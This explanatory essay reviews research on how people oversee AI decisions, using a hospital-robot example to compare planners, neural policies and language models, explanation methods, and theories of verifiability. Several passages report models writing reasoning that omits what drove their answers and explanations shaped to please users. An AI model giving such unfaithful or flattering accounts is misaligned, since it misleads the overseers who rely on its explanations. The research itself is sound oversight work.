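# How people judge whether an AI decision was correct, and which explanations help them oversee it

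## What it means to check an AI decision

Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define human oversight of AI as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system is running, to reduce risks sufficiently. Their definition appears in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar. Much of this work involves judging single decisions, such as a route, a diagnosis or a shortlist of job applicants. Developers often attach explanations to such decisions, partly to help people catch mistakes. Whether the explanations do help depends a good deal on the kind of system and the kind of mistake.

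Suppose a hospital robot delivering medicine to a ward can get there in 10 moves by corridor B or 14 by corridor A, and it takes A. A supervisor following it on a floor plan has to judge that choice, but three different situations would look the same on the plan. The robot may have made a plain error, such as heading for the wrong ward. It may be taking a detour that gets the medicine there later than necessary. Or a bed the supervisor can't see may be blocking corridor B, which would make A the sensible route.

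### Planners, learned policies and two kinds of mistake

A planner is a program that uses a model of the world, written by a person, to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, give such a model five parts: the facts that can be true or false, the available actions, the starting state, the goal, and the cost of each action. Every action has preconditions and effects. For example, a robot can move from junction 3 to junction 4 only if it is at 3 and the passage is clear, and the move leaves it at 4. A plan π is valid if its actions end in a state that meets the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, C(π) = Σ C(aᵢ), and a valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less.

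If every move costs 1, the route along corridor A costs 14 and the route along corridor B costs 10. When B is open, taking A is a detour, meaning a valid decision that reaches the goal at a higher cost than an available alternative. An obvious error is a decision that a person can see is wrong from one step or one fact, such as a route through a door the supervisor knows is locked. A detour contains no such step. Each of the 14 moves is permissible and the robot reaches its goal, so a supervisor who doesn't know about corridor B has no reason to object. Whether A is a detour also depends on the cost of each move. Suppose three of the moves along B cross a waiting room, and the hospital sets their cost at 3 each to keep robots away from patients. B then costs 7 + 9 = 16, so A is the better route even though it is longer.

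A deep-learning model has no such written-out parts. It is a neural network with many layers, and its decision rule is contained in a very large set of numbers that training adjusts to fit data. A network that takes in a situation and outputs an action is called a learned policy. Developers often train policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for good behaviour. Tambwekar and Gombolay point out that when a system takes a series of actions, there is often no immediate sign that one was wrong, and the consequences show only in hindsight.

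*Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025) describes a policy of this sort, for a robot that senses its surroundings by laser. The developers noticed that the robot often turned left, so they simulated a box 2.5 metres ahead, where the policy steered left, and generated 100 altered scenes in which it would have acted differently. In all 100, the only obstacles were on the left. The policy turned left by default in that scene unless something was in the way. Nobody had written this rule down, so the developers had to probe the policy from outside to find it.

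A language model that writes out a plan can easily pass for a planner, and on results alone the comparison is now fair. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set 360 planning tasks on which the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 245 and the best conventional planner 234. But the model is still a deep-learning model. Its plan is text that a neural network produced, with no readable goal, costs or search behind it that a supervisor could open and inspect. One of the tests brings the difference out nicely. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the tasks with a random string, which leaves the formal problem exactly as it was. The planners' results did not change. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 231 and GPT-5 from 205 to 152, so the meanings of the words had been doing some of the work. Nor does a language model come with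 a guarantee that its plans are valid, which is why the researchers ran every plan through a separate checking program. (If a language model hands the task to a planner and passes on the result, the plan does come from a planner. The models in this test had no such tools.)

The reasoning that many language models write out before they answer may not supply the missing record of the search. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) warns that training on such reasoning may make it look more careful without making the actual computation any more visible.

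### Right decisions and sound reasons

The hospital supervisor has two things to judge. Decision correctness is whether the action was right, given its validity and the available alternatives. Reasoning correctness is whether the system's grounds for choosing it were sound. A system can reach a right decision through unsound reasoning, or a wrong one through sound reasoning.

| | The grounds were sound | The grounds were unsound |
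|---|---|---|
| **A was the right corridor** | A bed blocks B, and the robot took A because a sensor had reported the bed. | A bed blocks B, but the robot took A because its policy turns left by default. |
| **A was the wrong corridor** | B is clear, but a normally reliable closure notice, out of date by a minute, still lists it as shut. | B is clear, and the robot took A because its policy turns left by default. |

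Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, applied the same split to 237 solutions that three language models wrote for hard physics questions, labelling the final answer and the first false step separately. In 130 solutions, both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and in 24 the answer was right but the reasoning contained an error. The other 83 had wrong answers, and all of them contained an error in the reasoning. This is roughly what one would expect, since physics questions are supposed to supply all the facts a solver needs. A hospital robot works with partial and ageing information, so sound reasoning should lead it to wrong answers fairly often.

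Judging the reasoning was also harder than judging the answer. Physicists labelled most of the solutions, and a debate between two language models was used to label all of them. The two sets of labels agreed on whether the answer was correct in 95.6% of cases, but agreed on whether the reasoning contained an error in only 79.3%.

How often a right answer comes with flawed reasoning varies a lot with the model and the standard used to judge the reasoning. In the physics solutions, it was 24 of 154 right answers, about 16%. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found 50 to 69% for three small language models, using a scoring threshold to identify flawed reasoning. *GRACE* (2026) instead started with flawed reasoning and found that 49.5% of the traces with at least one step that strayed from the supplied material still reached the correct answer. These percentages measure different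 things, but all are too high for a supervisor to infer good reasoning from a right answer.

The grounds for a decision matter because bad grounds tend to fail later, when conditions change. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied a network that represented chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar. This was correct, but the similarity came from text-like annotations printed on the images. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues.) A classifier built on that network reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, but on the more varied of its two image sources, it wrongly flagged 40% of the images without COVID-19. The left-turning robot is a mild case of this problem, since it looks clever on the day of the bed but wastes four moves the day after.

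The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002) draws a closely related distinction between the reason for which someone holds a belief and a good reason that the person merely has. Suppose the report of the bed is in the robot's memory, but the policy would have turned left regardless. An explanation that cites the bed then misstates why the robot turned left, even though it describes the corridor correctly. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for how well an explanation reflects what produced the decision. Sreedharan and colleagues set a similar requirement, called soundness, that the decision should change if the stated condition no longer holds. If the robot would still choose A without the bed, an explanation that cites the bed is unsound.

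*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The question specified that knowing the true reasons did not mean the decision was correct. Only 20% of 912 respondents put the chance above 50%.

### What the system had to go on, and what happened afterwards

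Because of the outdated closure notice, the planner's model lists B as shut, so the planner returns A as the optimal plan even though A is a detour in the actual building. A plan can therefore be correct given the system's model but wrong in the world. If a plan does not follow from the model, the fault is in the search, but if it follows and is still wrong, the model needs updating.

The supervisor's own model of the task can also be wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that avoids the direct path because its protruding arm might hit a wall. An observer who does not know about the arm sees a needlessly long route. People seem to make this kind of mistake readily. When *Immersive Explainability* (2025) asked participants how a robot picked its path, almost all the answers referred to the layout of objects in the scene, and hardly any to what the robot could perceive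 or do. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) notes that an explanation drawn from a planner's internal model is of little use to a listener whose picture of the task is very different.

Whether a decision was good is also separate from how it turned out. If the robot takes corridor B on good information and the medicine arrives late because a trolley tips over in front of it, the decision was still a good one. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) showed that people let the outcome affect their judgment of the decision. They gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including a heart operation with an 8% risk of death, and asked them to rate the thinking on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). The physician's decision to operate averaged 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when the patient died,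 though everything known beforehand was the same. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found a larger effect. It appeared even among participants who had said that outcomes should not count. Both studies concern human decision-makers, so it is an assumption, though a plausible one, that people judge machines the same way.

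Ignoring outcomes altogether would also be wrong. Baron and Hershey allow that an outcome can be evidence about things the decision-maker knew and the judge did not. A supervisor who can't see the robot's sensor data can reasonably become suspicious after five late deliveries, but the lateness adds much less for a supervisor who has the sensor record. Some evaluations of AI agents now require plans to be judged separately from their outcomes. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) instructs the evaluator to judge a plan using only the context and tools available when the agent made it, and counts any mention of what happened next as a failure of the task.

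### Kinds of explanation and what a supervisor can do with them

The explanations that researchers have tried on people come in a handful of forms:

- Highlighted inputs mark the parts of the input that weighed most in the decision, such as the laser readings from the mouth of corridor B.
- Similar examples set the case beside others that the system treated alike, perhaps earlier trips on which the robot also took A.
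- Named concepts put the decision in terms people already use, like "obstacle ahead".
- Contrastive comparisons answer the question "why A rather than B?" by comparing the chosen action with a named alternative, known as the foil.
- Displayed plans or search show the steps the system is going to take, or the options it considered along with their costs.
- Written reasons are sentences that give grounds for the decision, which a language model can produce before or after it answers.
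- A bare confidence score, say 92%, is a number with no grounds attached.

The contrastive form comes closest to what the hospital supervisor wants to know. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) argues that a plan is justified to a user if it proves at least as good as the one the user would have chosen, and that seeing the two compared gives the user evidence for accepting or rejecting the AI's plan.

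Readers can tell little about where an explanation came from by its form. In the navigation study *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, including flawed ones for the roughly 30% of directions that were wrong. For part of *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues fixed the AI's suggestions in advance and then produced explanations to fit them. This is a legitimate way to test a format, but it cannot show whether the same format would be faithful when applied to a real network.

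Once the supervisor has reached a judgment, they can accept the decision, reject it and ask for another, correct it by sending the robot down B, or stop the robot. If the supervisor wrongly forces the robot into a blocked corridor, it loses more than four moves. If the robot was right for a bad reason, it makes sense to let this trip go ahead and report the policy. Langer and colleagues describe a similar division for software that matches applicants to jobs, where overseers both review individual matches and monitor the algorithm as a whole, with remedies that range from redoing a task to retraining the model. An explanation can supply only the relevant information, and in their account effective oversight also depends on the person's power to intervene, self-control and intentions.

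People may like an explanation that doesn't help them check a decision. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a misleading explanation can satisfy users if it fits what they want to hear, and they advise against training systems to produce whatever explanations make users happy. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students compared language models' answers to questions about digital circuits. On seven questions that no model had answered correctly, students accepted a wrong answer as correct in 68% of their judgments, which the researchers attributed to how plausible the explanations were. Asking which model was right may have nudged students into picking one, so the percentage is probably somewhat inflated.

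Trust and accuracy can also change independently. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people judge plans from a language model, half of which were wrong. Explanations raised the average number of plans judged correctly from 1.52 to 1.76 out of 2 but barely changed trust. However, these explanations stated whether the plan was right, so they tested whether people would accept a verdict more than whether they could check the plan themselves. Letting people ask for a revised plan raised trust and slightly lowered accuracy, but neither change was statistically significant.

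People may not read the explanation at all. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the plainly incorrect option. Of those who had already passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with every one of them on that case, so they may have seen no reason to read its explanation.

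## What planners and neural networks can show about a decision

A supervisor can check only what the system can show. A simple program can list the facts and costs behind any two of a planner's routes, but someone has to devise a method for turning a neural network's internal numbers into a reason, and that method can give the wrong reason.

### Comparing costs

Planners for robots and vehicles often add up several kinds of cost. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, define a contrastive explanation for a planner of this sort, which steers a ship around other vessels. In a situation S, each candidate route τ has a total cost φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ), where every f is one term that a person can interpret, such as collision risk or deviation from the planned speed. The planner picks the route τ* with the lowest total. If the supervisor asks why it did not pick another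 route τ′, the foil, the explanation draws on this set of terms:

F_exp = { f ∈ F | f(S, τ*) < f(S, τ′) }

These are the terms on which the chosen route scores lower than the foil. The ship's planner has seven terms, so to keep the message short, the program reports only the term with the largest difference.

Suppose the hospital robot's planner adds a term for collision risk to the distance, in the same units.

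| | Distance | Collision risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor A | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Corridor B, as recorded | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Corridor B, as it is now | 10 | 2 | 12 |

On the recorded figures, A's total is 3 lower than B's. Distance favours B by 4 and risk favours A by 7, so F_exp contains only risk, and the explanation is that B carries a higher risk of collision. But suppose B's risk figure of 9 dates from visiting hours and the corridor has since emptied, so that the figure should be 2. B's total would then be 12, which is 4 lower than A's, and the planner would have been wrong to send the robot on the detour even though its arithmetic was correct.

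A supervisor can check the additions, the comparison and the fact that only risk favours A from the table, and can confirm the two distances with a floor plan. Checking whether 9 is still the right risk figure for B requires knowledge of the corridor. But A remains the better route as long as B's risk is above 6, so the supervisor needs only a rough idea of how busy the corridor is and some sense of what a risk of 6 looks like. Jose and colleagues make costs easier to interpret by pairing them with quantities that ship's officers already use, such as the closest distance to another vessel or the number of a traffic rule. The problem of outdated information about the surroundings could not come up in their simulation, which gave the planner perfect information about where the other vessels were.

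The one-line reason is a poorer guide than the full table. It omits that B is shorter, and the program can give it even when the search has failed, because the definition assumes that the chosen route has the lowest total. Suppose the recorded risk for B was 3 and a fault made the planner return A. B would total 13 against A's 16, but risk would still belong to F_exp (2 is less than 3), so the program could still give risk as the reason. Showing the totals would reveal the fault at once. But the totals cover only the routes in the table, and a corridor C with a lower total may exist.

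Much also depends on how the program builds the foil. Jose and colleagues use the best-scoring candidate with some feature an officer might ask about, such as a turn to port. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* lets the user replace one action and then runs the planner again, but its examples show that this can easily produce a poor foil. In one, the user asks why a plan uses two trucks for two packages, and wants the second package to go in the first truck. When the planner started from the beginning with that action required, it swapped the packages and still used both trucks. When it replanned only from that action onwards, in a version where one driver starts far away, it used one truck but kept the driver's long walk, which was no longer needed. Almost any plan would look good compared with one that included that walk. The walk disappeared when the steps before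 and after the change were replanned separately.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes the general idea of turning the user's question into an extra constraint on the planning problem. For example, "Why not B?" becomes "find the best plan that uses B".

### Model reconciliation

A cost table is little help when the supervisor's information differs from the planner's. A supervisor who doesn't know about the bed in corridor B, for instance, will think the robot is wasting four moves. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed that an explanation should close this kind of gap by giving the person facts that would make the plan optimal in their own picture of the world.

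Formally, let Mᴿ be the robot's model, Mᴴ the human's model, and π* a plan that is optimal in Mᴿ. An explanation E is a set of changes to Mᴴ, all of them taken from Mᴿ. It is complete if

C(π*, Mᴴ + E) = C*(Mᴴ + E)

where C* is the cost of the cheapest plan in the changed model. The minimally complete explanation is the smallest E that meets this condition. To find it, a program starts from the human's model and changes one fact at a time until π* comes out optimal. If the supervisor is unaware of the bed, a broken lift and a new charging point, the program mentions only the bed, since that alone makes A the best route. A simpler method would list every difference that concerns the actions in the chosen plan. It would miss the bed, because the plan never enters corridor B.

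A short explanation can stop justifying a plan once the person learns more. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot that must tuck in its arm before it moves, and tucking the arm also lowers its body. Someone who thinks the robot can drive off without tucking will see that step as wasted. Telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify it. But if they later learn that moving also requires a lowered body, the plan looks wrong again, because they now expect a separate lowering step. A slightly longer explanation, that moving requires a lowered body and that tucking the arm lowers it, justifies the plan whatever else they learn. A problem can also have more than one smallest explanation, and according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value explanations differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

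In this method, Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that the program has the human's model in the same formal language as the robot's, and that the human could work out the optimal plan from that model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the first assumption unrealistic for robots that assist people, and uses a language model to predict, from the user's question, how the human's model differs from the robot's. People don't always find the optimal plan, but Sreedharan and colleagues report that the explanations have still proved useful in studies.

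The more serious difficulty for oversight is that every correction changes the person's model to match the robot's. When the planner relies on the out-of-date notice that lists corridor B as shut, the minimally complete explanation is "corridor B is shut", and a supervisor who accepts it ends up with the same false belief as the planner. Chakraborti and colleagues do allow the person to dispute the fact and correct the robot's model instead. To do that, the supervisor must already know the fact is wrong or go and check, but there is only one fact to check.

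### Getting reasons out of a neural network

With a neural network, the first question is whether the stated reason had anything to do with the decision. Each of the common explanation methods can get this wrong in a different way.

**Input attribution** divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that these methods all depend on choices that users rarely see. Most of them compare the actual input x with a reference input x′, known as the baseline, and give each input i a share φᵢ so that the shares add up to the change in output:

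Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

One way to compute the shares is to switch the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change in the output from switching each input. Each average is that input's Shapley value, a concept from game theory. Calculating these values exactly for d inputs takes 2ᵈ evaluations, so programs have to approximate them beyond about 20 inputs. Another method, integrated gradients, moves from x′ to x in small steps and adds up how sensitive the output is to each input along the way.

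Sarpong and Commey use the example of the function f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). To apply this to the hospital, let f be the network's score for turning left, x₁ be 1 if there is an obstacle ahead, and x₂ be 1 if the left side is clear. Each input gets half the credit with a baseline of (0, 0), but the clear left side gets all of it with a baseline of (1, 0), which already includes the obstacle. Both answers are correct for the same network. The baseline acts as a foil that the supervisor didn't choose and may never see.

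Other choices can produce more plainly misleading answers. Some methods measure only how sensitive the output is at the actual input. For f = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, that sensitivity is about 0.03, although moving x from 0 to 1 raised the output by 0.99. An input that has already had nearly all its effect can therefore look irrelevant. Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some methods fail a basic test. If an engineer replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, the highlighted areas should change a great deal, but with a method called guided backpropagation they do not.

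The usual way to test an explanation's faithfulness is to delete the highlighted parts of the input first and measure how fast the network's confidence falls. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran this test on seven methods, using a network that classifies breast scans, and found that the result depends on how the parts are deleted. When they replaced image patches with an extreme dark value, the methods they compared scored between 0.346 and 0.358, where lower is better, and deleting patches at random scored 0.355. When they removed the patches from the network's computation altogether, random deletion scored 0.512 and the best two methods scored 0.336. One method, HiResCAM, went from slightly worse than random to clearly better. This is probably because the dark patches were unlike anything in the network's training data, so its confidence collapsed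 wherever they were placed. Looking at the highlighted scans would not have shown which methods were more faithful, because most of the methods that explain a specific diagnosis highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, yet their scores differed substantially. The network was only 57% accurate, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate networks.

**Nearest examples** are the stored cases whose internal representations are closest to that of the present case. A representation is the list of numbers h(x) that the network computes on the way to an output, and the program returns the cases with the smallest distance ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖. This distance is a reasonable measure of similarity, but it may include features that didn't affect the decision. Suppose the representation has two numbers, one for how blocked the way ahead looks and one for how bright the corridor is, and the steering depends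 only on the first. The present case is (1.0, 0). An earlier trip at (0.9, 3) closely matches it on the first number, but its distance is 3.0. A trip at (0.2, 0), when the way ahead was nearly clear, has a distance of 0.8, so the program returns that one instead. Cases can also match on a feature that the network uses but shouldn't, as with the chest X-rays that shared printed annotations.

**Concept readouts** start from labelled examples, such as scenes with and without an obstacle ahead. An engineer records the network's internal numbers for each scene and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can then output "obstacle ahead" whenever it detects the matching pattern. An accurate classifier shows that the information is present in the network, but later layers may not use it. For the left-turning robot, "obstacle ahead" would have described the scene correctly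 without explaining why the robot went left rather than right. To find out whether a concept affects the action, the engineer has to change the corresponding pattern inside the network and see whether the action changes.

### Written reasons

**Generated text** is the easiest kind of explanation to read and perhaps to overrate. A language model produces it a word or part of a word at a time, each conditioned on everything before it, so an answer can depend on the written reasons only if they come first. Even then, the model also has direct access to the question and may not need the reasons. *CASE* (2026) sets a strict standard, under which written reasoning is faithful only if the instruction affects the answer solely through the text.

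Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, ask for something looser. The text need not record every internal computation, but it should meet four conditions:

- Each step should matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
- The conclusion should depend on the stated steps and not on some unmentioned factor.
- The text should include every factor that was critical to the answer.
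- The steps should follow proper standards of reasoning.

The last condition concerns whether the reasoning is correct, while the first three concern faithfulness. A faithful account of a bad inference would have to include that inference, as Barez and colleagues partly concede.

Models often fall short on those three. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues review, researchers added a suggested answer to the question. Two reasoning models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned the suggestion only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. In another, a model asked how it had added 36 and 59 described carrying the one, but an analysis of its internals found that it had partly used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. Tests with planted hints can overstate the problem, because a model may omit the hint but describe the rest of its reasoning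 fairly. Still, when Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning, about 22% had methods or safety arguments that depend on the text being faithful.

Driving provides a more direct test, because some networks now write a comment on the scene and then output a path for the car. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the comments of four such networks, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", but left the camera images alone. Since any change of wording might disturb the path a little, they also paraphrased each comment and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. The remaining effect was small compared with that of blanking the cameras. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted comments that called for emergency braking,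 a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The paths were nearly identical as long as the network had either its camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) removed the comments, and no network drove much worse.

The design of these systems explains some of this. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some networks compute the text and the path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text, partly because long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. A comment such as "pedestrian in the crosswalk" may still be useful, because a supervisor can compare it with the camera image and conclude that the car should brake. The supervisor can then check the car's decision, but learns little about why the car made it.

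### Systems that are partly readable

Reward decomposition makes a learned policy look more like a planner with additive costs. Normally a policy learns one number for each action, its expected total reward. Here, the developers split the reward into parts, such as distance and collisions, and the network learns a separate estimate for each: Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a). The policy takes the action with the highest sum. The contrastive formula then applies with the sign reversed, so the reasons for choosing A are the parts on which A scores higher than B. Unlike the scores from most attribution methods, these parts add up to the number that determined the action. But each part is still a neural network's prediction, so if the estimate for collisions along B is −9, the supervisor can't trace it to a bed, a sensor or a record from visiting hours.

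A program can extract a decision tree from a neural network by running the network in many situations, recording its decisions, and fitting a small tree of yes-or-no questions to the record. Anyone can follow the tree, so its value as an explanation depends on how closely it matches the network. A tree that matches the network on 98% of 1,000 decisions mispredicts 20, and these may well be the unusual cases that a supervisor most needs to understand. If the tree replaces the network and makes the decisions itself, there is no mismatch, but performance is usually somewhat worse.

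Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, narrow the gap by designing the network so that rules can be extracted from it, with layers that behave like logical ANDs and ORs. After training, a program removes every connection that doesn't affect the robot's path (or, for policies that choose at random, that changes the probabilities by no more than a set amount), rounds the remaining weights to one of three values, and reads off the rules. These rules closely approximate the trained network. For policies that don't choose at random, an engineer can also edit the rules and load them back into the network, so a supervisor could have a rule like "turn left by default" removed. For driving, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, list translating a whole network into a readable model as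 one possible type of explanation, but give no examples of anyone doing it.

### How readable planners really are

The hospital planner compares two corridors, but real planners may search through millions of states, and a log of that search would be useless to a supervisor. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* makes this point, and adds that one can't expect an optimal plan once a problem involves time and real-valued quantities, so the user's suggested alternative may turn out to be better than the planner's. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, deals with problems that mix separate choices with continuous quantities such as speed or water level. These problems are undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. If a planner finds no plan that uses corridor B, either none exists or the search failed. Sarwar therefore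 adds a separate procedure that tries to prove, within set limits, that no plan exists.

A planner can display its hand-set weights, but that doesn't show whether they are right. In the cost table, one unit of risk counts the same as one move. If the weight on risk is w, the total cost is 14 + 2w for A and 10 + 9w for B, so A's is lower only when w is above 4/7 (about 0.57). A hospital that gave risk half as much weight would send the robot down B. The hospital has to judge whether the weight is right, and the person who chose it may have done so by trying values until the robot behaved sensibly.

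Some planners may return a plan without ever having compared it with the alternative a user asks about. Motion planners, which work out how a robot's arm or body should move through continuous space, often try random positions and stop when time runs out. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues) gives an example in which a robot reaches for a shelf and the user asks why it didn't go round the left side of the table. The planner hadn't found that path in the 10 seconds it had, but it did when given 30. Other planners improve a starting path little by little and can get stuck near a poor one. In both cases, the correct answer to "why A rather than B?" may be that the search never reached B, even if B was better by the planner's own measure. The program can find this out by running again with more time or a different starting path, but only after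 somebody has asked about B.

Finally, a planner may get its facts from a neural network. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that dividing a self-driving system into perception, planning and control makes errors easier to trace, but that errors in perception pass forward into the plan. Stein, in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, describes a robot that has to decide which unexplored opening to try first. It compares the expected cost of each:

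Q = D + P·R_S + (1 − P)(R_E + Q_next)

Here D is the cost of getting to the opening, P the chance that it leads to the goal, R_S the cost of continuing if it does, R_E the cost of exploring a dead end, and Q_next the lowest cost among the options that remain after that. A neural network estimates P, R_S and R_E from a camera image. Suppose the hospital robot is at the entrance to B, so D is 0. Going through B costs 10, exploring a dead end costs 8, and taking A costs 14, whether directly or after a dead end. If P is 0.5, trying B first has an expected cost of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 22 = 16, so the robot takes A. It would try B first if P were above two thirds. Stein's explanations likewise report the changes to a few estimates that would have reversed the choice.

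### Rebuilding the network

Stein's robot can also support the other side of the argument. If planners can contain unreadable parts, neural networks can also be given readable ones, and what matters is whether the displayed quantities determine the action. Baugh and colleagues' rules are one example. Developers can also add a layer of named concepts that the decision has to pass through, as researchers have done for a driving network. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* includes a hybrid system that makes the car's actions agree with the written reasoning by design.

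This doesn't have to make the system worse. Stein trained the robot's network with the same procedure that generates the explanations, and in simulated buildings based on real floor plans, the robot's average cost was 9.1% lower than that of a robot without learning. Using the explanations to correct bad choices increased the reduction to 12.7%. But forcing a system to base its decisions on something readable can backfire. *CASE* warns that if a language model has to derive its answer from its written reasoning alone, training may produce text that gives the answer away without explaining it.

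A rebuilt network also leaves the supervisor with a number to judge. The supervisor can easily confirm that P = 0.5 leads to corridor A, as a risk of 9 did, but has to know something about corridor B to tell whether either number is right. Somebody can look up where the 9 came from and see that it dates from visiting hours, whereas a neural network produced the 0.5 from a picture.

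## Theories of when an explanation helps people catch errors

Four theories of when explanations help people catch errors each address a different factor: how much work it takes to check a decision, whether the supervisor thinks checking is worth doing, how ready they are to object, and how much they could learn from the explanation.

### Verifiability

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check the AI's answer with less work than solving the task. The person can then accept the right answers and focus their effort on the wrong ones. This allows the pair to outperform both the person and the AI working alone, which researchers call complementary performance. If the explanation doesn't make checking easier in this way, the person can only follow the advice blindly or ignore it, so the pair does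 no better than the AI or the person would alone.

Their main example is a maze in which the AI says there is a way out and draws it. Finding a path may take a long search, but following a drawn line is quick. Even a poor AI can be useful when its answers are this easy to check. Suppose it is right only 10% of the time, but a person can always tell when it is right. Someone who solves 80% of the tasks alone will then get 82% right (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

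How quick a check must be to save time depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose checking the AI's answer takes time k, solving the task takes time s, and the AI is right with probability p. Checking first, and solving the task only if the answer is wrong, takes k + (1 − p)s on average, which is less than s when k < ps. For example, suppose tracing the robot's route on the floor plan takes 10 seconds and planning a route takes 60. If the robot is right 90% of the time, checking first takes 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 16 seconds on average. If it is right only 10% of the time, checking first saves time only when tracing takes less than 6 seconds.

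However, tracing the route shows only that the robot will reach the ward. Fok and Weld consider a maze with three exits, where the AI has to name the nearest one. They conjecture that drawing the path to the recommended exit won't help much, but drawing the shortest path to each exit will. Similarly, a supervisor who sees only A drawn on the plan can confirm that it is valid but may never notice the detour. A supervisor who sees both A and B can compare them by counting the moves, but can't rule out a shorter corridor C.

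To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanations gave people no way to check the AI's answer, and the person and AI together never outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. Most of these explanations showed which inputs mattered, for tasks like predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. In five results, four on answering questions and one on mazes, the explanations did allow checking, and the pair did better than either alone every time. In the other three, on sentiment, logical reasoning and image classification, the pair did better than either alone without a checkable explanation. But it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

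The pattern is less conclusive than it looks. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations were checkable, and the decision isn't always obvious. For example, they count written reasons as checkable for trivia questions but not for logical reasoning. The tasks also differ in whether people can check the answer itself, since anyone can confirm a path through a maze but nobody can confirm today what a defendant will do next year. Complementary performance is also a stricter test than oversight needs, because an explanation could help people catch considerably more errors and still leave the person and AI together less accurate than a very accurate AI alone.

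Explanations can also expose bad reasoning. For example, a doctor has good reason to be suspicious if a lung-cancer classifier highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld accept that this happens but think it rarely improves decisions, because wrong answers often come with credible reasons and right answers sometimes come with bad ones. A doctor might reject a correct diagnosis because the reason given for it is bad, and a doctor who avoids this mistake still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

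For a single decision, therefore, whether an explanation is faithful matters less than whether a person can verify it. A nurse can look for a bed that the robot's message mentions, even if the bed did not influence the robot's decision. Fok and Weld limit this claim to single decisions and expect faithful explanations to be more useful for debugging and audits.

An explanation that gives people no way to check the answer would count against the theory if it still produced complementary performance where the answer and confidence score alone did not. So would an explanation that people can check quickly and correctly but that doesn't improve their decisions. Researchers would have to measure ease of checking separately from decision quality, or "verifiable" could end up meaning only "helpful".

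### Effort and stakes

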